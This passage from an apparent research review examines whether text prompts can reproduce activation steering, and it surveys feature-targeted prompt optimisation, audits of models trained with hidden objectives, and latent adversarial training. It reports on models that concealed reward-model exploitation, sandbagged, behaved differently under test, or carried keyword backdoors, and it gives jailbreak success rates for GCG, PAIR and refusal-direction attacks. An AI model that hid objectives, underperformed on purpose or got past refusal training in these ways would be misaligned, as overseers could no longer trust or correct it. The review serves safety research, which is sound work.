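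The SALVE method first optimises a soft prompt on the numbers. It then asks the model to state its system prompt in words, and builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that make the numbers most probable. When the teacher's preference came from a written instruction, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. With these prompts, the model stated the preference 88% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the original instruction.

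GCG and several other common search methods didn't find a prompt that named the animal in any of their 20 runs, although a suitable prompt certainly existed. GCG's prompts made the numbers more probable than an empty prompt did, but the model stated the preference only 7% of the time, compared with 4% for the empty prompt. As with Akar's suffixes for refusal, a better score on the search's measure didn't guarantee the behaviour.

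In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector, added at every token and at several layers. The preference did not come from a written instruction, so there was no guarantee that a matching prompt existed. SALVE still recovered prompts that named the animal in some runs, across three models and nine animals, but much less reliably and in less fluent language. It recovered such prompts more often when the teacher's numbers also strongly affected a student model.

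In about a third of all runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but selected a different prompt that made the numbers more probable. Hu and colleagues suggest that a prompt can express less than a direct change to the model, so the best-fitting prompt may capture some other effect of the steering. They also judged each prompt by whether it named the animal, which isn't the same as making the model prefer it. Still, the successful runs show that a search can sometimes recover a readable description of a steering vector's effect without any information about what the vector represents.

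### Why the studies reach different answers

The table compares the main experiments. The studies with the most positive results compared activations at only a few positions, or not at all.

| Experiment | Positions matched | Standard | Search method | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akar, German | Marker tokens, four layers | Near match, then same behaviour | Gradient-guided token swaps | Replies in German | 87–100% |
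| Akar, refusal | Marker tokens, four layers | Near match, then same behaviour | Gradient-guided token swaps | No refusal phrases; harmful content | Partial |
| Mishra and colleagues, inversion | All question tokens, one layer | Exact match | Every token in turn | Identical activations | No match |
| Mishra and colleagues, worked examples | All question and reply tokens, one layer | Near match and same behaviour | None; up to 64 examples | Distance; no refusal phrases | Behaviour closer, activations further away |
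| Mishra and colleagues, GEPA | None during the search | Same behaviour | Repeated rewriting | Similarity to the steered reply | Failed |
| Bigelow and colleagues | None | Same behaviour | None; up to 128 examples | Probability of the persona's answer | Formula predicted behaviour closely |
| Hu and colleagues, steered teacher | None | Same behaviour | Soft prompt put into words | Prompt names the animal | Succeeded in some runs |

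Position matters because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix comes after the question, so it can't change the activations at the question's tokens. Mishra and colleagues steer at those tokens too, so Akar's suffixes would have failed their test however well they worked.

Text placed before the question doesn't have this limitation, and Akar tested it with Gemma. He searched for prefixes using two kinds of target, one covering only the marker tokens and the other also covering the question's tokens. The table shows how often the model answered in German at three steering strengths.

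| Target | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker tokens only | 17% | 60% | 67% |
| Question and marker tokens | 23% | 33% | 30% |

At the two higher strengths, including the question's tokens roughly halved the success rate, and Akar concludes that the wider target is generally worse. A likely reason is that the same number of prefix tokens has to match many more activation vectors. With a 15-token question and five marker tokens, for example, the wider target contains 80 vectors across the four layers, and the narrower one contains 20. But the success rate is the share of replies in German rather than a measure of distance from the target activations, and Akar doesn't report how well steering at both sets of positions works by itself, so some of the drop could come from the wider target being less effective at producing German.

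Zhu and Zhu found a similar pattern when they fitted steering vectors to imitate prompts. In OLMo 3 7B, the error in the attention output tended to grow as they added prompt tokens or steered at more positions. It is harder to fit one vector that works at many positions, just as it is harder to find a text that matches many activations.

A text may not need to match the steered activations at every position to reproduce the behaviour. Zhu and Zhu found that steering over a short span often keeps much of the effect. Steering for one to five tokens even influenced how the models formatted a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. A search could therefore fail to find text that matches steering at every token, even when text that imitates a much briefer intervention would produce the same behaviour.

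Zhu and Zhu don't know why the effect lasts after the steering stops. The model's internal state may stay changed, or the first words of the reply may influence the rest. If the first words are responsible, a text input that reproduces the effect may only need to start the reply the right way. For instance, a model that starts answering in German is likely to continue in German.

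## Searches and audits guided by interpretable features

Activating a feature is easier than matching a steered state, because the text has to move only one number instead of bringing thousands close to their targets at once. Some researchers optimise text until it strongly activates a chosen feature, and others give features to auditors who are looking for hidden behaviour in a model. Optimised text usually activates a feature more strongly than any passage in a large collection of real text, but it is much harder to produce the behaviour that the feature seems to stand for.

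### One number instead of thousands

Any direction w in activation space can serve as a feature. Its value for an activation h is the dot product w · h, a single number that measures how far h points along w. A difference of means gives such a direction, but only for a behaviour that the researcher already has examples of. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told what to look for. It is a small network that learns from a model's activations and computes

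f = φ(W h + b)

ĥ = W′ f + b′

The first line turns the activation h into a much longer list of feature values f, and the function φ sets most of them to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation from the remaining values. Because the network has to rebuild each activation from only a few features, many features come to respond to one recognisable kind of text, such as French prose or descriptions of magnets.

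The toy model from the first section shows why a feature is an easier target. The model answers in German when x, the first number of its state, is above 5. Suppose an autoencoder has learned a "German" feature with the value max(0, x − 5).

| Prompt | State | Feature value | Answers in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, steered | (6, 5) | 1 | German |
| A. What is the capital of France? | (2, 2) | 0 | English |
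| C. Nenne die Hauptstadt von Frankreich. | (10, 6) | 5 | German |
| D. Was ist die Hauptstadt von Frankreich? | (10, 14) | 5 | German |
| E. What is the capital of France, bitte? | (5, 5) | 0 | English |
| F. What is the capital of France? Answer in German. | (9, 1) | 4 | German |

C and D have the same feature value, although their states are 8 apart. No prompt reaches the steered state, but three exceed its feature value, and only those three get a German answer. Prompt E, which came closest when we measured distance across the whole state, has a feature value of zero.

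The advantage grows with the number of dimensions in the state. An activation in the open model Pythia-12B has 5,120 dimensions, so fixing the value of one feature leaves 5,119 free.

Unlike the toy feature, a real feature rarely determines the behaviour completely. A steering vector usually changes many features, and the behaviour may depend on several of them or on something the autoencoder doesn't capture. Text that activates one feature is therefore at best a candidate for a same-behaviour match, not an exact or near match, and someone still has to check what the model writes.

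### From a feature to a text

The simplest way to find text that activates a feature is to run the model over a large collection of text and list the passages that activate it most. One pass covers thousands of features, and every passage found was written by a person or program. But the collection may not contain a rare trigger.

The alternative is to write the text by optimisation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, score a text t of n tokens by

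f(t) − (λ/n) × (total surprise)

where f(t) is the feature's activation and a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. The weight λ sets how much a text loses for being unnatural. Two texts that they found for one neuron in Pythia-12B show the effect.

| Text | Activation | Average surprise | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
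| A plausible phrase ending "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| A garbled string ending "example," | 10.16 | 8.16 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

Raising λ shifts the preference from the garbled string to the phrase. The right balance differs between features, so the method, called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight texts, each with its own λ. In every round it uses gradients to propose one-token swaps, as GCG does, and keeps the best text for each λ.

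This neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples. EPO found that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and especially strongly to several such phrases in a row, which hardly anyone would write. At the same level of fluency, the optimised texts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the most activating passages from 500 million tokens of real text. Texts were reliably about examples only when the activation was above 5, and many unrelated texts produced lower activations. Thompson and colleagues warn that the texts with the most extreme activations may not represent what a neuron usually does.

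They also tested 50 random vectors, with no known meaning, at each of seven layers. With no limit on how surprising the text could be, EPO moved activations further along these directions than any passage in 100 million tokens of real text did. When they accepted only fairly natural text, the real passages moved activations slightly further. A large enough collection of ordinary text may therefore reach about as far along an arbitrary direction as a search for fluent text does.

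*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 205 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and Llama models. Among texts of roughly human fluency, EPO's activated the feature more strongly than the strongest real passages did for 95% of the features where the two could be compared. GPT-4o, which saw a description of the feature and its top passages but not the model's internals, beat those passages on only 17%. Sometimes the description misled GPT-4o, as with one feature that mostly responded to the number 1, which its published label didn't reflect.

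These searches give inconsistent results from one run to the next. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron from different random starts, the highest activation EPO reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found that even GCG runs from the same starting text reached activations that typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation known from real text. Their method builds its starting texts from likely next words and develops several groups separately, so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. On 486 features in Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than EPO on 78.6% and than GCG on 70.4%. A low activation after one run may therefore reflect a failed search more than a limit on how strongly text can activate the feature.

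The two comparisons of EPO and GCG gave conflicting results. EPO won on 92% of features in the test by Graham and colleagues, but on only 37% in the one by Cardoso and colleagues. This is probably because the first test counted only fluent text, which GCG seldom produces, while the second ignored fluency and used GCG to develop six texts independently. Cardoso and colleagues also had three people judge how well the texts for 60 features conveyed what each feature responds to. Texts with higher activations were easier to interpret, but modifying GCG to penalize unnatural text didn't help. Fluency may therefore matter little for understanding a feature, though it is important for judging whether an ordinary user would ever type the text.

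Graham and colleagues then tested whether such searches find text that triggers a behaviour. They trained copies of Gemma to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt, so they knew that a working text existed. They then searched for text that made the wrong answers more likely. When the password was "flower", EPO recovered it in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. When it was "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", neither method ever recovered it, probably because part of the password has no effect and the search gets no signal until every word is in place.

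Another model answered wrongly when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Searching by the model's answers also failed here. The researchers then trained a linear probe, which finds the direction that best separates two sets of activations, on prompts with and without signs of an audit. When EPO optimized its texts for that direction instead, they produced the wrong answers nearly every time. An internal target can evidently measure a search's partial progress when outputs can't. But training the probe required prompts that triggered the behaviour, and anyone who has those already has the kind of text the search is meant to find.

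### Audits with and without features

An auditor can also use features as clues and write the test prompts by hand. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had given a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and it also began to exploit the other five. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

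Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

| Team | Training data | Features | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | More than 70 | No |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI "that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about flaws in reward models. The passages that activated it most strongly were the invented documents.

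The result is weaker evidence for features than the table suggests. Team 4 lacked training data as well as features, so its failure doesn't show how much features help. The organisers had also planned a single team with features and split it only after this researcher had found the answer in 90 minutes, so Team 1's speed reflects how the teams were divided. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. That kind of search requires no access to the model. Features did better when the input was an example of the behaviour itself. Given a recipe with unwanted chocolate in it, they still led to the documents, while the search by meaning usually failed.

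The features also helped the teams explain the odd behaviour rather than find a trigger for it. The behaviour already appeared in response to ordinary requests, but the auditors did not know why.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or deferring to users who are wrong, and not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

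With only ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Sparse autoencoder features helped little on any type of model. The best tool, which needed no access to internals, used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. On the models that were easiest to audit, five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models trained most thoroughly against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

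The researchers single out one case in which features clearly helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits without features and in eight of 16 with them, because it could use active features about governance and regulation to choose its questions. Even in this case, a model that describes activations in words raised the count to 14, and two of the tools that generate varied prompts raised it to 15.

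The agent often failed even when it had a good clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that checking a hypothesis is easy but picking the right one from so many is hard. They expect agents more capable than Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make better use of such clues. In an audit exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, probes and sparse autoencoders helped to identify models that deliberately underperformed, but these methods were fragile and sometimes missed such models.

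### When the feature moves but the concept doesn't

A search that targets a feature assumes that the feature keeps its meaning as the search changes its activation. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption by changing one token at a time. They ranked an autoencoder's features by how strongly a text activated them, then used a version of GCG to find the token that moved a chosen feature furthest.

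In the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut", replacing "bounce" with "estate" moved one feature from rank 9,715 to rank 9. The researchers had chosen that feature because it ranked third for an unrelated headline about baseball. Across their tests, a single token could switch more than 60% of the chosen features on or off, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. The exceptions were features that a text barely activated. No replacement could switch these on, and many of them probably never respond to any input.

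Li and colleagues tested whether the model still represented the subject of each text by training probes on its activations to recognise, for instance, whether a headline was about business. After the changes, the probes misidentified the subject at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The model's overall representation of the text had hardly changed, although the autoencoder's features had. The evidence is weaker for individual features, because the probes tested only the broad subject of each text. Swapping "bounce" for "estate" does change the headline's meaning, so some features should change too.

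Ordinary rewording was much less disruptive. The researchers had another model replace one word with a synonym, 50 times per text. This changed the set of most active features by about 30%, but none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. They tracked only the most and least active features in this test, which are the least likely to switch by chance, but optimised tokens still switched off most of the strongly active ones.

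A feature can therefore be a fair guide to the concepts in ordinary text but a poor target for a search. An auditor who reads the features that a normal prompt activates is using them as a guide to ordinary text. A method that tries thousands of tokens to raise one feature's value is likely to find inputs that raise it, whether or not they express the concept.

### When the direction moves but the failure doesn't

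The reverse gap appears when text suppresses a direction that seems to control a behaviour, and the behaviour doesn't follow. Researchers can remove a direction from inside a model by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

where r is the direction, scaled to length one. If r = (1, 0), the state (4, 3) becomes (0, 3). The first number disappears and the second is untouched.

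In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) took a direction associated with refusing requests in an older seven-billion-parameter model, and compared removing it internally with adding text optimised to suppress it. With the added text, 91% of replies to harmful requests contained no standard refusal phrase, compared with 39% without it. But a stricter judge, which considered what the replies said, found harmful content in only 1% of replies with the added text, compared with 62% when the researchers removed the direction internally.

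Counting refusal phrases would have made the text seem nearly as effective as the internal edit, which eliminated the phrases from 98% of replies. But a reply can avoid those phrases by changing the subject or making no sense. Akar's suffixes for refusal showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

One possible reason for the gap is that text, unlike the internal edit, can also change activations in directions other than the intended one, as the worked examples in the previous section may have done. If those changes disturb how the model represents the question's content, the model neither refuses nor answers the question.

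The gap isn't universal. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, report that text aimed at internal directions was almost as effective as steering on several newer small models, under an evaluation that also considered whether replies were harmful. The 1% may therefore reflect one model and a short search more than a general limit on text. It does show that researchers need to measure separately whether text suppresses a direction and whether it causes the failure.

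### What ordinary conversations do to known directions

Researchers can observe how ordinary text changes a model's internal state instead of searching for unusual text. They already have the text that caused any change they observe, but they still need to determine whether the change matters.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, built difference-of-means vectors for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up, and confirmed by steering that the vectors produced those traits. They then measured how far a prompt had moved the model along each vector before it began to reply:

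(h · v) / ‖v‖

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. Over prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, this number correlated with the strength of the trait in the reply at between 0.75 and 0.83. Most of the correlation came from the contrast between types of prompt, and it was weaker among similar ones. The measure may therefore catch an instruction to flatter more easily than a subtle drift towards flattery.

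The researchers applied the same vectors to a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The replies that scored highest for flattery often came from romantic or sexual role-play, and those that scored highest for making things up often answered vague questions. Other models had written these replies, which the researchers were screening as possible training data. The finding therefore links kinds of conversation to a direction, but it doesn't show how far a user's message alone would move a particular model along that direction.

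*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to that question. The researchers had three open models play hundreds of characters and computed the direction that separates the models' usual helpful persona from the others. Steering away from the usual persona made the models more likely to take on a different identity. In long conversations where another AI model played the user, the models stayed near their usual persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or the user pressed them about their own nature.

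The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to give a harmful reply. Keeping its activations within their normal range along the axis made such replies less common, which suggests that drift helped cause them. Finding these texts required no search, and people have similar conversations every day. Drift isn't itself a failure, though, since a model also has to leave its usual persona to play a villain in a story.

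A model's internal representations of being tested are a harder case. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's pre-release testing, Anthropic reported that suppressing these representations made the model misbehave more often in some evaluations. Anthropic suppressed them by steering rather than prompting, so the result doesn't show that a text input can produce the same internal state.

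Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied a harmless case in which the text equivalent to steering is known. They trained a model to add type hints, optional notes about data types in Python code, mainly when it took a request to be a test. Steering made the model behave as if it were in normal use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of testing. An ordinary coding request without that sign has a similar effect, because the researchers trained the model to behave differently in tests and normal use. For Sonnet 4.5, the equivalent text would be a test realistic enough that the model doesn't represent it as one, and steering alone can't show how realistic the test would have to be.

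## Whether training against internal attacks also protects against text

Searching for text that reproduces each internal failure is slow and can miss text that exists. Researchers can also test indirectly whether internal failures and text failures share mechanisms. If they do, training a model to withstand internal attacks should also make it harder to attack with text, and the models most vulnerable to internal attacks should also tend to be the most vulnerable to text attacks. Experiments support both predictions, but with large exceptions.

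### A precedent from malware detection

Security researchers had already faced a similar problem with malware detectors, which convert a file into a list of features, such as the elements the file contains, and classify the list. A researcher can alter the list until the detector classifies it as harmless, but there may be no working malicious file with those features.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested whether training a detector on altered lists of features protects it against altered files. For malicious PDFs, this training worked well for detectors that relied on a file's content but helped little for those that relied on its structure. Both kinds of detector did better when the researchers held fixed the features that malware needs to work.

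Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for text classification, botnet detection and malware detection in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Training on unrealistic attacks sometimes protected a model as well as training on realistic ones, and sometimes added little protection. Researchers therefore have to check whether the protection carries over for each kind of system.

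### The two-step training loop

Latent adversarial training repeats two steps. An adversary first looks for the small change to the model's activations that most increases the loss, a number that is high when the model's reply is far from the desired one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it behaves well despite the change. Casper and colleagues write the whole procedure as

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

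Here f stands for the layers up to the one under attack and g for the layers after it. The adversary adds δᵢ to the activations for prompt xᵢ, yᵢ is the desired reply, L is the loss, and θ is the set of model parameters. The bound ε limits the size of δᵢ because an unrestricted adversary could make any model fail.

The toy model from that section can illustrate one round. Prompt A, an English question, has the state (2, 2), and the model answers in German when the first number is above 5. Suppose its developers want English answers and set ε to 4. The most damaging change is (4, 0), which moves the state to (6, 2) and produces a German answer. Training then raises the threshold from 5 to 7, so no permitted change to A's state produces a German answer.

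This also blocks some text. A prompt with the state (6.5, 4) would have produced German before and now produces English, although its state is 4.9 away from A's, outside the range the adversary searched. The prompt fails because it relied on the same number as the internal attack. But prompt F, which asks for an answer in German and has the state (9, 1), still works. A threshold of 11 would block F too, but the model would then answer questions written in German in English, because the first number in their state is 10.

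Real models could show all three effects: protection against attacks not used in training, text attacks that still work, and a loss of useful behaviour. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes theoretical work on the first, including a finding by Fu and colleagues that training against suffixes of one length can protect a model against quadratically longer ones. Neither the theory nor the training loop guarantees that a real model will be safe, even within the bound, because the adversary takes a limited number of gradient steps on a limited set of prompts and may miss the worst change.

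### Removing a trigger without knowing it

Casper and colleagues tested the method on problems that the training data didn't reveal. They planted trojans, which are hidden responses to particular triggers, and trained each model on clean data under internal attacks. For comparison, they trained other copies under attacks on the input or under random changes to the activations. They varied the strength of each method and measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness.

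With an image classifier, latent training improved this area by 68% more than training on input attacks did, on 18 kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training. With a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, the advantage on misleading examples written by people was only 1.1%. But the "input" attacks in the text experiment were changes to the embeddings, which the researchers used to avoid a compute-intensive search over words. The experiment therefore compared attacking an early vector with attacking a slightly later one, so the 1.1% doesn't mean that latent training gives little protection against text.

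They also trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget planted trojans. Latent training did better on one dataset and embedding attacks on the other, although the trojans were the same. Under some settings, every method made a trojan harder to remove. The researchers didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

In these experiments, the adversary only tried to push the model away from good replies. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific target instead. For each prompt, they had both a good reply and a bad reply ỹᵢ, and the adversary looked for the change that made the bad reply most likely:

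min over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ)

Their trojan experiment is the clearest evidence that training on internal attacks can prevent a particular text failure. They used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful replies whenever a secret keyword appeared, so each model certainly had a text trigger. The training against internal attacks never used the keyword, only general examples of harmful and harmless replies, as if the developer knew roughly what the failure looked like but not what triggered it.

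A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. For one model, the score with the keyword was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary training and 2.7 after training with internal attacks. Training with internal attacks also greatly reduced the keyword's effect in the other models, but didn't always eliminate it. Another model still scored 3.9 without its keyword and 0.0 with it.

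Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. They then tried to recover the knowledge with text prompts. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the original model scored 0.575 for familiarity with them, compared with 0.116 for the model trained to forget without internal attacks and 0.039 for the one trained with such attacks. When the questions were in Spanish, the two trained models scored 0.038 and 0.012.

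### Protection against jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training under attacks on both the embeddings and four later layers. The table shows how often several kinds of text attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

| Text attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
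| Optimised tokens (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Fixed opening for the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many examples combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Much of the improvement came from refusal training alone, except against PAIR. Adding internal attacks to the training cut the remaining attack success rate by at least half in every row. Because the training combined two kinds of internal attack, these figures don't show how much the deeper one contributed. The figures may also be too high in all columns, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the replies their automated grader counted as successful attacks were not.

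Training against attacks on the embeddings alone can also help protect against text attacks. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained five models this way. On 40 harmful requests, the training reduced the average success of three text attacks on every model, and one version of Phi-3-mini resisted them all. The same training without the attacks didn't make Gemma more resistant to text attacks, which suggests that its improvement didn't come from the extra examples of refusal alone.

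Training with internal attacks is attractive mainly because it takes less computation than training with real text attacks, which a method called R2D2 generates using GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that one such text attack takes about 128 times as much computation as an attack on the embeddings.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2024) used a more specific internal attack in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They found that a range of text attacks work partly by suppressing the direction associated with refusal, so they removed that direction from the activations during training and taught the model to refuse anyway. This made three models more resistant to many text attacks. The protection may transfer because the internal edit and the text attacks act on the same direction. But Cakar and colleagues showed that text can suppress a refusal direction without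 producing the harmful behaviour.

### Text attacks that still work

An average over a few attacks can hide large differences between them. Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, used 40 harmful requests to test models trained in several ways. They also counted a request as unsafe if the unmodified request or any of their text attacks produced a harmful reply. The last column of the table shows how often each model answered harmless questions that sound dangerous.

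| Training of Llama-3-8B | GCG succeeded | PAIR succeeded | Anything succeeded | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Embedding attacks | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent attacks, released model | 0.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Latent attacks, retrained | 17.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Reworded requests | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
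| Reworded requests with embedding attacks | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

Training against embedding attacks protected the model well against GCG but not at all against PAIR. This is probably because GCG keeps the request and adds tokens to it, while PAIR rewords it entirely. The embeddings of a reworded request can be far outside the small region around the original where the training attacks took place. The toy model had the same limitation with prompt F.

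Dékány and colleagues addressed this by first rewording the requests and then attacking the embeddings of the reworded versions. Neither kind of training alone brought the share of unsafe requests below 70%, but combining them reduced it to 25%. Training against internal attacks therefore seems to extend protection to inputs close to the training texts, but not to remove the need for varied texts.

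Part of the protection may also come from the model refusing more requests of every kind, rather than from a shared mechanism. After training with embedding attacks, the model answered fewer than half of the harmless questions, just as a higher threshold in the toy model would block legitimate German answers. A model that refuses more often will also resist more text attacks. To attribute the improvement to a shared mechanism, researchers would have to compare models that refuse harmless requests equally often.

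Results also differ between research groups. On another model, Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after training against embedding attacks and on 40% after R2D2 training. Dékány and colleagues found nearly the reverse, 42.5% and 7.5%. They also could not reproduce the released latent-trained model with its published code, as the table shows. With 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the large differences on Zephyr-7B.

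Automated attacks are also weaker than human experts. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experts to attack four defences over several turns of conversation. The experts succeeded much more often than six automated methods did against every defence. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed while chatting with their own models that the models sometimes refused a request phrased as a command but accepted it in a different grammatical style.

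### Whether internal weakness predicts weakness to text

The second prediction concerns differences between models. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. But a correlation this high gives their p-value of 0.0075 when there are only four data points, and all of them were versions of Gemma. The correlation is also between losses, which don't measure how often either attack succeeded.

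Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had been trained to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology, a process called "unlearning". They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five text attacks and six kinds of tampering, and measured how much the models' scores rose on a multiple-choice test. Two kinds of tampering changed the embeddings or the activations. The other four changed the model's weights, either by pruning, which removes the least important weights, or by fine-tuning, a short period of further training.

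Models that were more vulnerable to embedding and latent attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. The correlation is informative because none of the unlearning methods used these text attacks in training. Its statistical strength is harder to judge because the models are far from independent. All but one of the 65 came from eight training runs, with eight snapshots from each. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and don't use their p-values as formal tests.

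The UK's AI Security Institute also contributed a text attack that most of the team had no access to. Embedding and latent attacks predicted its success only weakly. Two other kinds of tampering, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text, still predicted it fairly well.

This is surprising if each internal failure is thought to have a text counterpart, because pruning and unrelated training don't target any particular behaviour. A simpler explanation is that unlearning removed the knowledge more thoroughly from some models than from others. Where the knowledge was only weakly suppressed, almost any disturbance, from text or inside the model, could bring it back. That would produce a correlation even if individual internal attacks had no matching text attacks.

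The success rates of different text attacks across the models also correlated with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97, while their correlations with tampering success were generally lower. Other text attacks are therefore better predictors of how a typical text attack will do, and Che and colleagues found that adding tampering results did not improve such predictions. Tampering results did help predict the success of the most effective text attack, improving the fit from 0.77 to 0.83 with four attacks as predictors.

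### Whether internal attacks set an upper limit

A correlation helps to rank models, but a developer may also want to know how successful text attacks could be at worst. Tampering could provide an upper bound if it always succeeded at least as well as text. In the unlearning experiments, the more effective of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and the AI Security Institute's attack on 60.

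These limits come from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, so they don't show that steering or other activation edits would give an upper limit. They also depend on which attacks the researchers tried, so a better text attack could exceed them, as the exceptions show.

Even where the limit held, it was often very loose. In the model with the best balance between unlearning and general ability, the strongest text attack raised accuracy on the biology test from 26% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%, near the original model's 70%. An evaluator who saw only the tampering result would know that the model still held the knowledge or could quickly relearn it, but not whether any user could extract it with text prompts.

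Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the five text attacks, although nine models are too few to rule one out. Fine-tuning was at least as effective as the best of these text attacks on every model except one, which its developers had trained to comply with everything. But an attack by the company Haize Labs that spreads over several turns of conversation could succeed more often than fine-tuning. The success of tampering did correlate with the success of that attack, so it could indicate which models were weaker even though it underestimated how weak they were.

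### A model that resisted text but not steering

Mishra and colleagues report a case in which a model's vulnerability to text attacks differed from its vulnerability to internal attacks. They tested 572 harmful requests on a Llama-3-8B model that had undergone latent adversarial training. They applied a simple text attack that influences how the reply begins, and separately steered the model away from refusal. The figures are the shares of replies that contained no standard refusal phrase.

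| Model | No attack | Simple text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The training eliminated the measured effect of the text attack but barely reduced the effect of steering, even though steering is also an internal attack. Sheshadri and colleagues, who developed the training method, changed activations only at the prompt's tokens and limited the size of each change. Mishra and colleagues steered at every token, including those of the reply, which the model had not been trained to resist.

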